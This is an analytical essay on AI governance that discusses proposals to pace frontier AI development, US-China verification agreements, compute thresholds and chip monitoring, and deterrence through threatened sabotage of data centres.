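On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would add risk assessments, compulsory testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. The limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a system to act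 as people intend). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called this delay substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks, so most of the progress that would feed into the model still happens.

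The waiting periods would slow AI development more. If companies used the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add about two months to the first date and three and a half to five months to the second. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. None of these measures comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for.

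Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a different objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but a foreign government could not confirm it. Investors did not seem to think the delay was expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day.

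### Washington's response

Within 72 hours of the September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express reports. Yet officials had been discussing the subject with the industry for months. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked to the White House about the need to pace development, according to Axios.

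The administration has since accepted some of the proposed checks, but not a slowdown. Amodei credits it with the incident channel to Beijing and with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he says encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Officials had also held back particular products. Nolan reports that they made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, though there were few published rules.

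Support for a slowdown is wider outside the White House. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Gottheimer, a member of Congress, backed the July request and called for mandatory rules. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. This support could increase domestic pressure on the president to look for a way to check on China, though it doesn't provide one.

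### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, also from the AI Futures Project, recommends a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The plan includes a five-year pause. It assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement.

Each government would declare its computing power and open its data centres to auditors. The declarations give auditors specific claims to check. If a country declares 40 large sites and satellite images reveal a 41st, its rival can object before anyone has worked out what the extra chips were doing.

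Plan A also makes AI research transparent to the public, which would stop either country from gaining a secret lead in methods. Critics object that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware that auditors could not monitor. Restricting such a method to the two governments would also be dangerous, because each could use it without the other knowing. The plan therefore tries to slow the search for better algorithms.

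Meanwhile the number of chips keeps growing, which shortens the response window, as in Gan's model. Plan A includes assets that can be destroyed if the deal fails, which could help. A country that has lost its chips needs time to replace them, so a breakdown would not have to start an immediate race. This safeguard works only if each side can still destroy the assets during a crisis and both would lose about as much.

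### A stricter agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose going further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. The AI Futures Project lists their proposal, under the name Plan S, as an alternative to its own.

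The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its initial executive council. The agreement would limit the total number of arithmetic operations a developer could use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would cover any new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

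No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power applies from about 750 H100s. An H100 running at about half its top low-precision speed performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would take two years to reach the upper limit, where the ban begins, but only a week to reach the lower one, where approval is required. The chip limit would therefore help enforce the ban much more than it would help enforce the approval rule.

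Better algorithms would weaken both thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would then need no approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Plan A would instead address the problem by making research public.

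Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign the full agreement. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding more demanding obligations as political support grows. The early stages resemble the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments began in 2026, but these do not commit either government to the later stages.

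### What inspectors would look at

Verification would need several layers, because a cheat who gets past one may still leave traces in another.

| Question | Method | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the existing chips? | Sales records, power use, intelligence, inspections | National intelligence and partial records |
| Where do new chips go? | Tracking from the factory | Export licences for some sales |
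| What are the chips doing? | Inspectors on site, and later devices on the chip | Early work on the devices |
| What are researchers working on? | Interviews, whistleblowers, approved methods | Outside evaluators at some American companies |

Inspectors would have to find existing chips as well as count new ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so existing chips matter even though new production may soon far exceed them. New chips are much easier to track because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones.

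At a known data centre, inspectors would try to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to do this eventually, because such mechanisms would require fewer visits and reveal less information. To monitor research, investigators would rely on interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These could cover much of the field, because only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to contribute to the work the agreement would ban.

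Governments could probably start declarations, interviews and visits to known sites within months of an agreement, since these need staff and legal authority more than new technology. Finding hidden chips would take longer. The on-chip mechanisms are probably years away, because engineers must design them, let both sides try to defeat them, and then deal with the chips already in use. No one can give a firm date for this. After signing their 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union took 16 years to agree on how to verify it and to ratify it.

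### Secrets, and reasons to stay

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can reveal too much, and AI companies already face a small-scale version of this problem. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. An American company that is reluctant to open its files to an American nonprofit would be far more reluctant to open them to a Chinese official.

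Even limited access to an AI company can produce useful information. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. A state could learn how fast a rival is improving its models this way, without seeing their code. But this information could also frighten a government that had thought it was further ahead.

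Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, but accept them because they think a race would be worse. A government that doubts the danger of a race has no reason to accept the leaks.

Good monitoring also can't make a government want to stay in an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to prepare to threaten trade limits to encourage a mutual deal.

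The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how penalties and monitoring could work together. In that game, racing against a restrained rival was worth 5 and joint restraint was worth 4. A trade penalty of 1.5 on a state that races alone cuts its payoff to 3.5, which turns the game into a stag hunt. Each state then needs to be at least 80% confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If monitoring also raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, the required confidence falls to 67%. Monitoring without the penalty would not have been enough. The numbers are illustrative, and the penalty would work only if Washington could keep it up while China withheld rare earths in return.

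Fear of losing control of AI could change states' incentives without threats. The New Indian Express draws on the model by Roussel and colleagues in which a leader pauses and a laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not when its chip supply is cut. By this reasoning, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more to bring about an agreement than another export control, provided Beijing believed the evidence.

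### Limiting an industry

Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT limits on missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether the AI running there is training its successor or answering users' questions. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert similarly argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI development, whose pace governments would be trying to control.

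Unlike scrapping a battleship, shutting down data centres would also stop services that companies and hospitals use every day. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting inputs, which inspectors can count, and leaving existing models in use. But if the chips remain in working order, a government that expels the inspectors can begin a banned training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the industry after dismantling it might take a decade or more, which would give other countries far longer to respond. They still prefer to keep the chips and rely on verification and a willingness to enforce the rules.

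Enforcement of the treaty would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. It could extend to disrupting a project that was trying to build superintelligence, by force if necessary, even in a country that had never signed.

### Does a slowdown help the follower?

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China could take the lead. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and on copying American models so that democracies keep a large enough lead to slow down safely.

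ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the danger of Chinese companies gaining ground during an American slowdown is smaller than it looks, because they benefit so much from following American companies. Besides distilling American models, they copy methods that have already worked and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American laboratories held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to learn from.

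Direct limits on computing power would reduce the United States' lead by more. ChinaTalk uses an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that this puts them 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

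Amodei's controls partly conflict with this argument. The more completely Washington stops Chinese companies from learning from American models, the larger the American lead becomes, but the less an American slowdown would slow China. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data harvested by copiers by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

Lifland thinks even a well-protected American lead would be far too short, because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. Scher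 and colleagues add that a deal between the two countries alone might last only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, so their coalition would try to include nearly every country.

### Planning the exit

An agreement can end because the danger has passed or because the agreement has failed. In the first case, Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the limits once alignment researchers had years of success and broadly agreed on methods for controlling superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and an internationally monitored project to do the development. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Leaders who wanted AI's benefits sooner would face constant pressure to declare the conditions met, so the agreement would have to settle in advance who decides whether they have been.

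States also need a plan for the agreement's failure. In Gan's baseline case, cooperation stops being workable after about 19 months. If states know this, each has reason to prepare for the final month, and its preparations may look like cheating. The two years' notice required by the 1922 naval treaty gave rivals useful warning because battleships took longer than that to build. But a state leaving an AI agreement could use a notice period to prepare a training run for the day the period ended, unless inspectors stayed until then and the chip limits were lifted gradually.

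Leaders might also suspect a secret project they cannot find. Scher and colleagues recognise that a government would then have to weigh the chance of such a project succeeding against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence itself. An agreed procedure for urgent inspections would give the government something to try first, though it would not remove the dilemma.

### Restraint through threats of sabotage

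Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first through covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

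The proposal is attractive because it needs no treaty and little trust. States already spy on each other and have cyberweapons. A believable threat of attack would also lower the payoff for racing alone, as Salib's trade penalty would. Fear of attack would then slow the race even if both governments wanted to win it.

The effect on coordination capacity is less promising. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its data centres, bury them or spread them out, and to treat inspectors as scouts for an attack. To limit these effects, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states make clear what would provoke an attack, keep data centres away from cities, and use inspections to reduce misunderstandings. But then the strategy needs some of the verification it seemed to avoid, since a state has to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial project before it attacks. The RAND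 essay mentioned earlier also expresses doubt that either country could stop the other's project without nuclear weapons. If the threat frightens states but doesn't deter them, it would encourage secrecy without slowing development.

### Taking the lead first

Other strategists want the United States and its allies to gain a decisive lead, then negotiate from it. Scher and colleagues place Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* among the proposals to race ahead while slowing opponents. In it, he suggested that a coalition of democracies use a clear advantage in AI to achieve military superiority, while offering to share AI's benefits with countries that joined. In his 2026 essays, he still favours a large lead but now wants to use some of it for safety.

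The case for this strategy is reasonable if one expects Beijing to cheat. A government that is far ahead can survive being deceived, so it can slow down before it has perfect inspections. The race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives some support, because in it competitors who know they are far apart have less reason to cut precautions. A lead could also give the weaker side a reason to bargain while it still has something to offer.

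However, the strategy requires racing until the lead is decisive. It also gives China reason to race, because Beijing cannot know what terms a dominant United States would offer or whether it would keep to them. The measures that protect the lead, such as export controls and secrecy about models, also leave the two countries with fewer shared records and contacts to build a later agreement on.

Negotiators could reduce this problem by developing inspection methods while the race continued, as the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked. Otherwise, the United States would have to start building verification after it had secured its lead. By then, the most dangerous systems would be imminent, and its rival would have spent years learning to do without American cooperation.
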